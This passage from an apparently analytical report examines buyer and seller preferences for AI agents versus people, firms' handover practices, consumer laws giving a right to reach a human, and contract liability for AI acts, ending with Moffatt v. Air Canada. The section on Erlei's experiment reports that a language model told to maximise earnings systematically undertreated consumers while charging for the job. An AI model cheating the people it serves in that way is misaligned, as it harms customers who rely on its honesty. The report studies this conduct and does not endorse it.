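Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, looked more closely at what changes people's minds about letting an agent buy for them. Fifteen participants each judged some of 270 imagined purchases of clothes and hotel rooms, based on real shoppers' review histories. Playing the shopper, they chose whether the agent should not buy, ask first or buy automatically. The researchers varied the price from 12% to 90% of the shopper's limit, and also varied the product information, the right to return the item and the time pressure.

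Even when everything was favourable, participants withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers. They refused the purchase in only four of those 37 and wanted the agent to ask first in the other 33. Participants disagreed most about price and how well the item suited the shopper's taste, and agreed most about whether the shopper could undo the purchase. They allowed automatic purchases in 50% of answers about hotels and 25% of answers about clothes, although a hotel stay usually costs more than a shirt. This suggests that a spending threshold alone would be a poor guide to when people want an agent to ask first.

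The participants were spending imaginary money, and two of them had co-written the paper, although the main results held without those two. A more basic problem with using such studies as evidence about accountability is that someone who tells an agent to ask first wants to keep the decision for themselves, which is different from wanting a person at the seller to answer for the product. Some people also just like shopping. In a survey by the University of St.Gallen, about half of respondents said that it was enjoyable and should therefore not be fully automated.

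### What happens when an AI system does the selling

The best-known experiment on AI sellers is quite old. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to get sales calls about loan renewals from either a chatbot or a human worker. The chatbot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones when customers did not know it was a chatbot. Disclosing this at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

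Presumably the same lender stood behind the loan in every group, so a company was still liable when customers learned that the caller was a chatbot. They did learn that no human was calling, but Luo and colleagues' explanation of the effect has little to do with accountability. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker if the disclosure came late in the call or if the customer had used AI before.

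A much larger experiment, reported in *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), found no such penalty. It tested a sales agent called Javo on 100 websites. Twenty of these sites, which sold furniture, hotel stays, holiday rentals and beauty products, already had human staff answering a live chat. On those sites, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo, which told them it was an AI assistant, went on to buy or book, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Allowing for chance, Javo's true rate could be from 5% lower to 6% higher than the human rate, in relative terms. Customers were about equally satisfied, and a conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

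This result warrants caution because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, found many of the sites through its clients and agencies, and claims no independent review of the statistics. Visitors also chose whether to open the chat, so those who talked to Javo may have differed from those who talked to staff. Javo could pass a visitor to a person on request, so a buyer who wanted a human could start with the AI agent and ask for one later. The experiment did not test how Javo would have done without a person available to take over.

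The choice of AI model made a big difference. Across all 100 sites, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than that of an agent with the same interface and disclosure that ran on GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model. If Tannenbaum had compared the human staff only with the GPT-5.2 agent, the humans would probably have had the higher conversion rate, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that buyers want people. But human staff and Javo asked what the customer needed before recommending something in 81% and 82% of conversations, respectively, compared with 61% for the GPT-5.2 agent.

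Luo's customers received an unexpected phone call about a loan, whereas Tannenbaum's visitors opened a chat while looking at sofas and hotel rooms. Saying that people got over an aversion to AI sellers between 2019 and 2026 is therefore too simple an explanation. Even within online retail, the measured effect depends on what the AI is compared with. According to Tannenbaum, the pre-sale chatbot in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service at all.

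Debt collection provides some evidence from calls where people have more to lose. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that AI callers were much worse than humans at getting borrowers to repay. Switching to human callers after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers first called by AI had repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to an AI caller may feel less binding. If so, sellers may have their own reasons to keep a person involved, since buyers might take that commitment more seriously.

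AI debt collectors sometimes outperform human ones. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, AI callers collected 49% to 94% more than human workers when the emotion they displayed suited the situation. The AI callers did not disclose that they were AI, so the result is a better test of their performance than of how borrowers feel about owing money to a machine.

People can prefer AI to a human in a supervisory role. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 259 people read about a manufacturer that used either an AI or a human to check that it behaved ethically. Their average intention to buy its athletic shoes was 4.88 with the AI and 4.53 with the human. The effect is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the purchase was hypothetical.

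### When the seller has to fix the problem

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a guarantee can replace a human. Its experiment imitates markets such as car repair, where only the expert knows what the customer needs.

Each consumer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem. They could keep 1.6 points by walking away, or approach an expert and receive 10 points, minus the price, if the expert solved the problem. The points counted towards a small cash bonus. The expert could use an expensive treatment that solved both problems or a cheap one that solved only the small problem. Some consumers faced human experts, and others faced a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to earn as much as possible.

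| Rule | Approached a human expert | Approached an AI expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert may cheat freely | 66% | 44–50% |
| Expert must solve the problem | 78% | 77–78% |

Consumers clearly preferred humans when experts could cheat, but the preference disappeared when the expert had to solve the problem. Under that rule, consumers got a result without a named person who would explain anything, and for most of them this was apparently enough.

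I think this is the best experimental evidence for the view that a liable company can replace an answerable person, but it has limits. With a few hundred people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about seven points. The stakes were also tiny. Liability always worked in the game because the expert could not leave the problem unsolved, whereas a real seller can dispute the claim, delay the repair or go bankrupt.

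Avoiding the AI expert was also reasonable when cheating was possible. In its basic version, the model always used the cheap treatment and charged 5 points. A consumer who approached it paid 5 points for a 50% chance of receiving 10, and so earned nothing on average, compared with 1.6 points for walking away. Most human experts were honest, although about 30% intended to cheat at least one consumer. So consumers may have been looking for honesty and treated being human as a rough sign of it.

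Another part of the experiment supports this. Erlei let human experts hand their decisions to a language model and choose its goal. When consumers could see the goal, experts who set the model to maximise everyone's total earnings attracted more business than experts who made the decisions themselves.

### Whom people blame after a failure

People who blame software don't necessarily expect it to pay. Forrester found that consumers expect the AI platform to be held responsible if an agent makes a mistaken purchase, but aren't confident that anyone will protect them. Nguyen and colleagues describe earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. In both cases, people seem to have looked to an organisation that could pay rather than to an individual employee.

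People also blame the users of an AI system. In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants blamed the human user in every scenario, often for giving poor instructions or not switching the system off. Some blamed the programmer. Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors similarly shifted blame to victims and users.

How much blame people assign depends on what they think the system could foresee. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking experiment, the 50 participants in the first study rated the system's ability to foresee the result at 68 out of 100 and the user's at 38. People may therefore have some sympathy for a buyer whose agent does something surprising, at least if the agent seems clever.

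A purchasing manager who relies on AI advice may be less protected from blame than one who relies on a person's advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people considered a decision-maker more responsible for selfish behaviour after following AI advice than after following the same kind of human advice, but punished both equally. If bosses react the same way, the manager is right to worry about looking bad but may not need to worry about losing pay. The experiment tested selfish behaviour, though, and a boss might react differently to an honest mistake over carton sizes.

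None of these studies measured whether customers came back, which would matter more than a blame score to a seller deciding whether to name a responsible person.

### Other reasons to prefer a person

A buyer can prefer a person for at least four reasons that have nothing to do with having someone answer.

- They may expect the person to be more accurate or more honest. Erlei's consumers had good reason to.
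- They may find a person warmer or better at understanding them, as Luo's customers and Gartner's buyers did.
- They may hope to bargain. Tannenbaum trained Javo not to offer discounts outside the site's policy, and a customer who wants to haggle has little use for such an agent.
- They may just be used to people. Prior experience with AI weakened the effect of disclosure in Luo's experiment, and 31% of Accenture's respondents said that one successful low-risk purchase would make them more comfortable.

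Each of these reasons should weaken under different conditions. Buyers would no longer prefer people for their accuracy if they saw good evidence that the AI system makes fewer mistakes. A better manner, the power to give discounts and more experience with AI would remove the other three reasons. Even then, a buyer who wants someone answerable should still want to know whom to call about the packaging machine.

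If 70% of buyers in a survey prefer a human, we still know very little about how many want a person who is answerable for the decision. It could be nearly all of them or hardly any.

### An experiment that would separate them

To find out, researchers would have to vary who makes the decision separately from who answers for it, and measure how much buyers will pay for each. Suppose they offered the packaging machine to four groups of buyers, showing each group the same specification, record of past failures and promise of a refund from the seller. Here are invented results for the highest price the average buyer would pay.

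| Who prepares the quotation | Company answers, nobody named | Company answers, and so does a named engineer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI system | $200,000 | $203,000 |
| Person | $201,000 | $204,000 |

In this example, having a person prepare the quotation is worth $1,000 to the buyer and having a named engineer answer for it is worth $3,000. An ordinary survey in which people choose between "AI" and "a human" compares the top left of the table with the bottom right. It would measure a preference worth $4,000 without separating these two effects.

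The two might also overlap. If buyers would pay $204,000 whenever a person prepared the quotation, whether or not the seller named an engineer, that would suggest they already treat that person as answerable for it. Adding two more groups with no refund promise would test how much of the engineer's value a company guarantee can replace.

People exaggerate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical, so researchers should use real purchases. A standard method is to ask for the buyer's highest price and then draw a price at random. The buyer buys the product at the random price if it is no higher than their figure, and otherwise gets nothing. Naming a false figure can therefore only hurt the buyer.

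The main obstacle is probably the number of buyers needed. If valuations of the machine typically differed by about $10,000 between buyers, it would take roughly 3,100 buyers to detect a $1,000 effect reliably, and about 12,500 to detect an overlap of that size. Researchers won't find 12,500 companies that want a packaging machine, so it would be more realistic to use cheaper products, repeat the test at $20, $200 and $2,000, and see whether the value buyers place on a named person grows faster than the price.

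Nobody appears to have run this experiment for commercial purchases, but researchers have tested parts of it, mostly in health care. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 1,027 Danish adults to choose repeatedly between imagined hospital AI systems. Responsibility for the final decision accounted for 46.8% of the weight in their choices, and the system's performance for 6.6%.

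These numbers depend heavily on the options respondents were given. Either the physician or the AI system was responsible, and an AI system can't pay compensation or lose a licence. Respondents were in effect choosing whether anyone would be accountable, and a liable hospital wasn't an option. Every system also performed at least as well as a physician, and Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that performance would probably have counted for more if some had performed worse.

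In 2023, Toh, Chan and colleagues repeated the study with 596 people in Singapore (*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, 2025). Their wording separated the two questions better, because the AI system always made the suggestion and only the responsibility for it varied. Responsibility again had the most weight (31.5%), but only slightly more than whether someone could explain the suggestion (27.7%). In both countries, it mattered much less whether the hospital used the system for severe illnesses as well as minor ones.

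Neither study included a price. *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Screening* did, with patients paying up to €40 towards the screening. Seeing a physician instead of an AI system mattered slightly more to people than the difference between free screening and paying €40. But the study varied who did the screening, not who would answer for a missed cancer. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 3,000 Americans, varied clinician oversight separately from performance, but oversight is only part of answering for a decision.

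A seller could run a simple version of this experiment without academics. It could have its AI system prepare all the quotations, put an engineer's name and phone number on a random half of them, and count the orders. Repeating this at several prices would show roughly how much more buyers would pay when an engineer was named. The engineer would have to answer calls and be able to act on complaints, because otherwise the test would only measure the effect of printing a name.

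## How firms divide sales and service between AI and people

Most companies start by automating common, low-value cases where mistakes are easy to correct, and keep people for high-value and unusual ones. A firm that only wanted to save money would divide the work in much the same way, so this division is weak evidence that customers want a person who is accountable to them.

### Which cases are worth a person's time

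In Tannenbaum's experiment, a conversation cost $3.40 with a person and $0.06 with the sales agent Javo, a difference of $3.34. Suppose a firm's AI system gets 2% of cases wrong and a person would get 1% wrong. Using a person then saves an average of 1% of the cost of a mistake per conversation, which is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than $334.

| Case | Sum involved | Cost of a mistake | Saving from using a person | Cheaper choice |
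| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling a customer where a parcel is | None | $5 | $0.05 | AI |
| Correcting an invoice | $5,000 | $50, since the next invoice can fix it | $0.50 | AI |
| Changing a non-refundable holiday | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 | Person |

The invoice involves five times as much money as the holiday, but software can handle it because the firm can undo a mistake. If one wrong invoice in ten led to a dispute that cost the firm $5,000, however, the average mistake would cost $550, and a person should handle the invoices too. Regulation can also require a firm to offer a person even when that costs more than it saves.

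AI can also lower the cost of human service. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), advisers at the cosmetics company used to have to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and can now type a prompt instead. If the cost of a human conversation fell by the same 64%, from $3.40 to about $1.22, it would be worth using a person whenever a mistake cost more than $116. Better tools for staff could therefore lead firms to return some cases to people.

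### Klarna's AI assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a firm that automated too much and then changed its mind. In February 2024, it announced the first month's results for a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The announcement, which appears in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, gave these figures:

- The assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents.
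- Customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 minutes before.
- Repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and customer satisfaction was on par with that of human agents.

The 11 minutes probably does not measure staff time. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, but 700 full-time employees work only about 112,000 hours a month. The figures are consistent if people handled nearly four chats at once, or if customers spent much of the 11 minutes waiting. Either way, each chat probably saved customers much more time than it saved staff.

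The satisfaction score is also hard to interpret unless the AI and the people handled similar cases. Suppose people satisfy 90% of customers with simple problems and 70% of those with difficult ones. If the AI takes all the simple cases and satisfies 70% of those customers, its score matches that of the staff, who now handle only the difficult cases, even though the staff would have satisfied 90% of the AI's customers.

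Klarna attributed the drop in repeat enquiries to greater accuracy, which may be right, but repeat enquiries also fall when customers give up. *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, by Unless, makes a similar point about the "deflection rate", the share of cases that never reach staff, which also rises when customers give up.

A firm that copied Klarna could easily cut too many staff. Suppose it has 300 cases a day, of which 200 take a person 5 minutes and 100 take 20 minutes. An AI system that handles all the short cases takes on two thirds of the cases but only one third of the work. If the firm then dismisses two thirds of its staff, those who remain have 2,000 minutes of work a day and time for only 1,000.

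In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost in organising customer service and that quality had suffered. Klarna was recruiting people again, and he wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person. In principle they already could, since Direct Selling News had reported when Klarna launched its AI assistant that customers would still have the option of a live agent.

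The 700 in Klarna's announcement was an estimate of the assistant's workload. Klarna did lay off about 700 employees in 2022, before the assistant existed, but TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* reports that the two figures are unconnected. Later accounts have oversimplified these events. Chum (2026), in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, says that Klarna laid off 700 workers and then discovered that it needed experts for complicated cases. Of these claims, the need for experts is plausible.

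Klarna has clearly given AI more to do since then. In November 2026, it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that finds a product, buys it and handles returns (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). The customer pays only once the product arrives. PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026) covers the company's quarterly results from the day the waiting list opened, which included $4.5 billion of spending on its card. These sources don't show how many people now work in Klarna's customer service.

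### Walmart's small suppliers

Walmart automated negotiations with its smallest suppliers first. It uses software from Pactum, whose chatbot bargains with suppliers by text. Chain Store Age reported that Walmart's planned pilot would cover suppliers of low-volume, niche products. Contracts with these suppliers are part of the "long tail", the many contracts that are individually too small for a large company's negotiators to bother with. Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand told Fortune (2021) that the average Fortune 500 company had $240 million locked up in inefficient deals of this kind.

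Before a negotiation, Pactum's analysts work out a "value function", or how much each possible term is worth to the buyer. For example, a buyer that borrows at 6% a year saves about $197 by paying a $40,000 invoice 30 days later. A price cut of 0.5% would save it $200. The chatbot can therefore let the supplier pick whichever of the two it minds less. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, the buyer decides beforehand on the rules, the thresholds and the conditions for involving a person.

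Pactum has said that its software negotiated with 2,000 Walmart suppliers simultaneously and saved an average of 3%, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. If a human negotiation cost $2,000, a 3% saving would cover that only on contracts above about $67,000. If an automated one cost $20, the minimum would be about $670. But on a $10 million contract, a person who got 3.1% off instead of 3% would save another $10,000, which would easily cover the extra cost. Walmart would therefore have reason to automate negotiations for small contracts first, even if no supplier cared whether it was dealing with a person.

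Suppliers do not seem to mind negotiating with a chatbot much. Fox Business reports that roughly 75% preferred it to a human, and Procurement Magazine (2026), in a June interview favourable to Pactum, says that 80% of Walmart's suppliers preferred the experience and thought the outcome fair. But many small suppliers previously had no negotiation at all. In Freethink's *Can AI negotiate?*, Rand says that they felt more heard because the chatbot offered them more than they had before. Suppliers that prefer a chatbot to no negotiation might still prefer a person for their largest contract.

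By July 2026, Walmart was using Pactum at scale for payment terms and price discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). Strategic suppliers and major contracts still need human judgement, according to the June interview. The automation seems to have spread to many more suppliers but not to much larger contracts.

There seem to be no well-documented cases yet of an AI system closing a large sale by itself. Javo sells furniture and hotel stays, and Pactum's known work for Walmart is mostly routine. This may change quickly, and companies have little reason to publish their negotiating methods.

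### A complaint reaches a person

Suppose the manufacturer's plant manager tells the seller's AI system on Monday morning that the packaging machine is running at 90 cartons a minute. The system can spend up to $5,000 on a remedy. It suggests new settings, which raise the speed to 95. The plant manager then asks to borrow a second machine by Friday, when the supermarket expects its food.

The seller's rules require a handover if a customer asks for a person, disputes what the contract means, reports the same fault twice or wants a remedy above the system's limit. A loan would cost $8,000, so the case goes to the service manager. To deal with it, the service manager needs to see:

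- the conversation in which the seller's system promised 120 cartons a minute
- the test results, including the size of carton
- the settings already tried and the speed they achieved
- the request for a loan machine and the Friday deadline
- anything the AI system has already promised since the complaint.

If the service manager can approve remedies of up to $20,000, the loan can go ahead immediately. A full refund of $200,000 would still need approval from the head of sales. If the service manager can only apologise and open a ticket, the plant manager has someone to talk to but no remedy, and loses some of the time before Friday.

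The handover can also lose information. An AI system might summarise the case as "machine slow, settings adjusted, customer unhappy" and leave out the carton size. The service manager would then reasonably send a technician to check the settings again. The technician would arrive on Wednesday and find nothing wrong, with two days left to find another solution. A summary saves reading time, but the service manager also needs the original records, because the AI system may not have recognised which detail mattered.

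Even a well-informed manager with enough authority can have too many cases. Suppose the service manager can handle 10 cases a day on average, and that cases arrive at random and vary in length. With 8 new cases a day, the standard formula for a single queue gives an average wait of 0.4 working days. With 9.5, an increase of less than a fifth, the average wait is 1.9 days, almost five times as long. A firm that plans to keep its people busy all the time will therefore have long queues, and the right to speak to a person does not help the plant manager much if the first reply doesn't come until Wednesday.

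### A sale reaches a person

A handover during a sale has different risks, because the customer can still buy elsewhere. Suppose that before the original purchase, the manufacturer's agent asks for 8% off and for compensation if the machine runs below 120 cartons a minute. The seller's AI system is allowed to offer discounts of only up to 5% and can't agree to that compensation, so it pauses the negotiation and alerts the head of sales.

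The head of sales needs to know what the system has already offered, how much profit is left at 8% off and, most importantly, which cartons the buyer intends to use. Someone who sees only the discount request may settle the price in five minutes. Seeing the compensation request too would give them a reason to ask why the buyer is worried about speed. The head of sales could then agree to the compensation on condition that an engineer first tests the machine with the buyer's cartons.

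If the buyer's agent must buy by five o'clock and the seller's head of sales is travelling and can't approve the terms, the agent may accept a competitor's offer. The seller could have its system give an honest estimate of the delay, or name a deputy who can approve the same terms.

Human discretion over price also affects which buyers ask for a person. If the AI system can give 5% off and the head of sales can give 10%, a buyer of a $200,000 machine could save an extra $10,000 by asking for a human. Buyers will soon learn this, and the seller may conclude that they value human contact when they only want the discount. Giving the AI system and the person the same price limits would make that mistake less likely, while still letting the person agree to unusual terms.

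### Laws that give customers a route to a person

In most of the EU, a business can still use a chatbot without offering contact with a person. The Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to give consumers a quick and efficient way to contact and communicate with them. According to Unless, the Court of Justice accepts a chatbot for this purpose under certain conditions. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) says that EU consumers have no general right, covering all sectors, to insist on human contact.

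Several newer laws create such a right for particular customers.

| Law | Who can ask for a person | How quickly | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Consumers buying financial services remotely | During business hours | Applies since 19 June 2026 |
| Spain's Ley 10/2025 | Consumers using basic services or dealing with large firms | Generally within three minutes | In force; firms have until 28 December 2026 to adapt |
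| California's new law | Customers in California | Within 15 minutes, or by appointment within one business day | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023) required member states to adopt rules by December 2025 and apply them from June 2026. The adopted text from the Council of the EU gives consumers who use a trader's online tools a right "to request and to obtain human intervention" before they sign. After signing, the right applies only "in justified cases". The directive's introductory text says these may include renewals and major difficulties, and that human intervention before signing must be free.

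The right is part of an article on adequate explanations, and the trader has to prove that it complied with the article. The person's main job is therefore to help the consumer understand the contract, and the article does not require the trader to let that person change the price or terms. If another EU law has its own rules on explaining a particular financial service, those rules apply instead. Ireland and other countries put the directive into national law in 2026, and the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran describes the result as a right to speak to a human instead of an AI chatbot.

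Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), requires chatbots to let customers ask for a person at any point in the conversation. That person must give some identification and reply in real time. The firm must answer 95% of these requests "on average" in under three minutes. It is unclear how the percentage and the average fit together, but Clifford Chance, in *Los servicios de atención al cliente* (2026), takes the rule to mean that on average at least 95% of requests must get a response within three minutes.

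An unhappy customer can then ask for a supervisor or a quality department during the same conversation. If the transfer takes longer than three minutes, the firm may call back the same working day. It must give each complaint a reference number and, if it rejects the complaint, specific reasons. These rules directly address lost context and long queues. Customer service must also let customers get a refund when the law entitles them to one, but the law doesn't authorize every operator or supervisor to approve it.

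The Spanish law covers companies of any size that provide basic services such as water, energy and passenger transport. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers if they have at least 250 workers, turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and telecoms companies mainly follow their own sector's rules. Firms have until December to adapt (KPMG, 2026), so there is no evidence yet on how well the law works.

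The California rule lets a company schedule a conversation instead of keeping enough staff on duty to answer everyone immediately, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). A scheduled conversation would be fine for a question about a bill but less useful to someone whose flight leaves in an hour.

The EU may extend its rules further through the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). As proposed, the act would apply 12 months after entering into force. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, says that it covers AI agents acting on people's behalf, but Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its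 Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether it would protect consumers well enough in that area. The main subjects listed in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) include manipulative design, personalisation and fairness in contracts, but not a right to reach a person, and the final law may not contain one.

All of these laws protect consumers, so the food manufacturer would probably have to negotiate for a named contact in its contract with the seller.

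### Does the demand for people slow automation?

In ordinary customer service, letting customers ask for a person probably affects which cases a firm automates more than whether it automates at all. At Tannenbaum's costs, a firm with 100,000 conversations a month would spend $340,000 a month using only people. If an AI system answered everyone first, the firm would spend $40,000 if 10% of customers then asked for a person, and $176,000 if half did.

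A legal response deadline could be much more expensive for firms with few customers. A shop that gets five requests a day and must answer each within three minutes needs somebody available all day. Spain's law exempts most small shops through size thresholds, but it still covers small bus companies and water suppliers.

In large sales, even a weak preference among buyers for dealing with people can justify keeping a person involved. If the seller makes $10,000 on a packaging machine, and a call from a salesperson raises the chance of a sale by two percentage points, the call is worth $200 on average. A call that costs $100 is therefore worthwhile, although it makes no difference 98% of the time. The seller can still automate the search for customers, the first quotation and most of the paperwork.

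Klarna's experience fits this pattern, since its assistant handled two thirds of chats while customers could still choose a live agent. It is much weaker evidence that customers rejected AI because nobody was answerable. Siemiatkowski blamed poor quality and also stressed that customers should be able to reach a person, and either concern could explain the hiring. A company can also resume hiring because it kept too few people for difficult cases, even if its AI handles the simple ones perfectly.

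These explanations lead to different predictions. If poor performance is the cause, requests for a person should fall as the AI gets better. If the firm has too few staff, customers should complain about the queue after a handover, and hiring should help without any change to the AI. If customers want a person for other reasons, some will keep asking for one even when the AI has quickly given them the right answer.

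If customers served by an AI system come back less often than those served by a person, a firm could test whether poor performance is the reason. It could randomly assign similar cases to the AI or to a person, give both the same authority to offer refunds, and compare only the types of case that both resolve equally well. If the difference remains, poor performance is unlikely to explain it.

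## Who is bound when an AI system makes a promise or a contract

Even if nobody at the food manufacturer read the order for the packaging machine, and nobody at the seller knew that its AI system had quoted 120 cartons a minute, neither company can get out of the deal for that reason alone in most legal systems. Courts treat what the software did as the company's own act, then apply the ordinary rules on contracts and careless statements.

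### Contracts that nobody read

Two American statutes established that software can form contracts long before there were AI agents. One is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under the version in the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms.

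The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers interstate and foreign commerce. Under section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2004), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it. A court may still refuse on the usual grounds, such as fraud or mistake. The rule also applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", a condition the section does not explain.

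The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in July 2024, goes further into attribution. It is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for legislators. A court applying it to the packaging machine would go through roughly these steps:

1. Under article 5, the contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it.
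2. Under article 7, the court looks first for a procedure that the two companies agreed on for deciding whose act is whose.
3. If they agreed on nothing, the act belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, so a manufacturer that rents its agent from a software company would normally still be the buyer.
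4. The manufacturer cannot deny that the act was its own just because the outcome surprised it.

Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other side may not rely on an automated action if the company using the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that. If the seller's system had quoted 1,200 cartons a minute, anyone who buys packaging machines would suspect an error, so the seller would have a good argument that the manufacturer could not hold it to that figure. But 120 is a believable speed, so the seller would probably be bound by it.

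Uganda has an unusual rule that comes closer to requiring human involvement. Under its *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011), a company that uses an electronic agent is bound whether or not it reviewed the terms. The party dealing with that agent is bound only if a person representing it could have reviewed the terms before the contract was formed, though that person need not have read them.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

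When a company sends an employee to buy a machine, it relies on the law of agency. The employee has actual authority to do what the company has permitted, and apparent authority to do what the company has led the seller to believe is permitted. Suppose a purchasing clerk may spend up to $150,000 but agrees to pay $200,000. The company has to pay if it gave the seller reason to think the clerk could agree to that price, for instance by honouring similar orders in the past. Otherwise, the seller can usually sue the clerk for claiming authority the clerk lacked.

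An AI system cannot take the clerk's place in this arrangement. A legal agent consents to act for the principal, owes it loyalty and can be sued. Software has no legal personality, so it can have no duties and cannot be a defendant. UETA calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its official comment treats the program as a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. UNCITRAL's guide also describes automated systems as tools with no independent will.

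This makes it easy to identify the company behind an act but harder to know what happens when the tool exceeds its instructions. Suppose a manufacturer instructs its AI agent to spend no more than $150,000, and the agent agrees to pay $200,000. If the agent is just a tool, the manufacturer probably has to pay, since it chose the tool and a surprising result is no excuse. If a court draws on agency law instead, the seller may have to show that the manufacturer made the agent look authorised to spend that much. The model law leaves agency law in place. It also includes the phrase "for that purpose", so the manufacturer could argue that it never used the agent for the purpose of spending $200,000.

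In most purchases, the two approaches probably lead to the same result, because a company that connects an AI agent to a supplier's ordering system and lets it place orders has made the agent look authorised. The difference matters more if the seller has seen the mandate and so knows that the agent is over its limit. An AI agent can't be sued as a human clerk could, so one of the two companies has to bear the loss. If the agent has also paid for the order, the payment system's dispute rules may apply too.

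Companies can remove some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance what their AI agents may do and how each side will check. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved.

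The UETA drafters assumed in 1999 that programs would act only within their preset programming, but they foresaw machines that could learn and write their own instructions. They expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if such machines appeared. There is still little case law on this, so confident claims about how courts will treat an AI agent that negotiates are mostly extrapolated from cases about simpler software.

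### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case is about a chatbot's wrong answer on a plane fare. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page stating that Air Canada would not consider requests made after travel.

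Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the flight out and C$845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still would not pay the reduction. It offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt says they did not accept.

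In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance by the customer, and a resulting loss. Rivers found that a business owes its customers a duty to take reasonable care that its statements are accurate, and that Air Canada had not taken that care. He found Moffatt's reliance reasonable because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another. He also found that, without the misleading statement, Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

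Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, and people often report that description as the airline's own. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

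Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. The damages appear to be $20 too low. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used $1,630.36. He also put the reduced price of the outward flight at $474.23, but the fare, charges and tax he listed add up to $464.23. Correcting both sums gives damages of $670.88.

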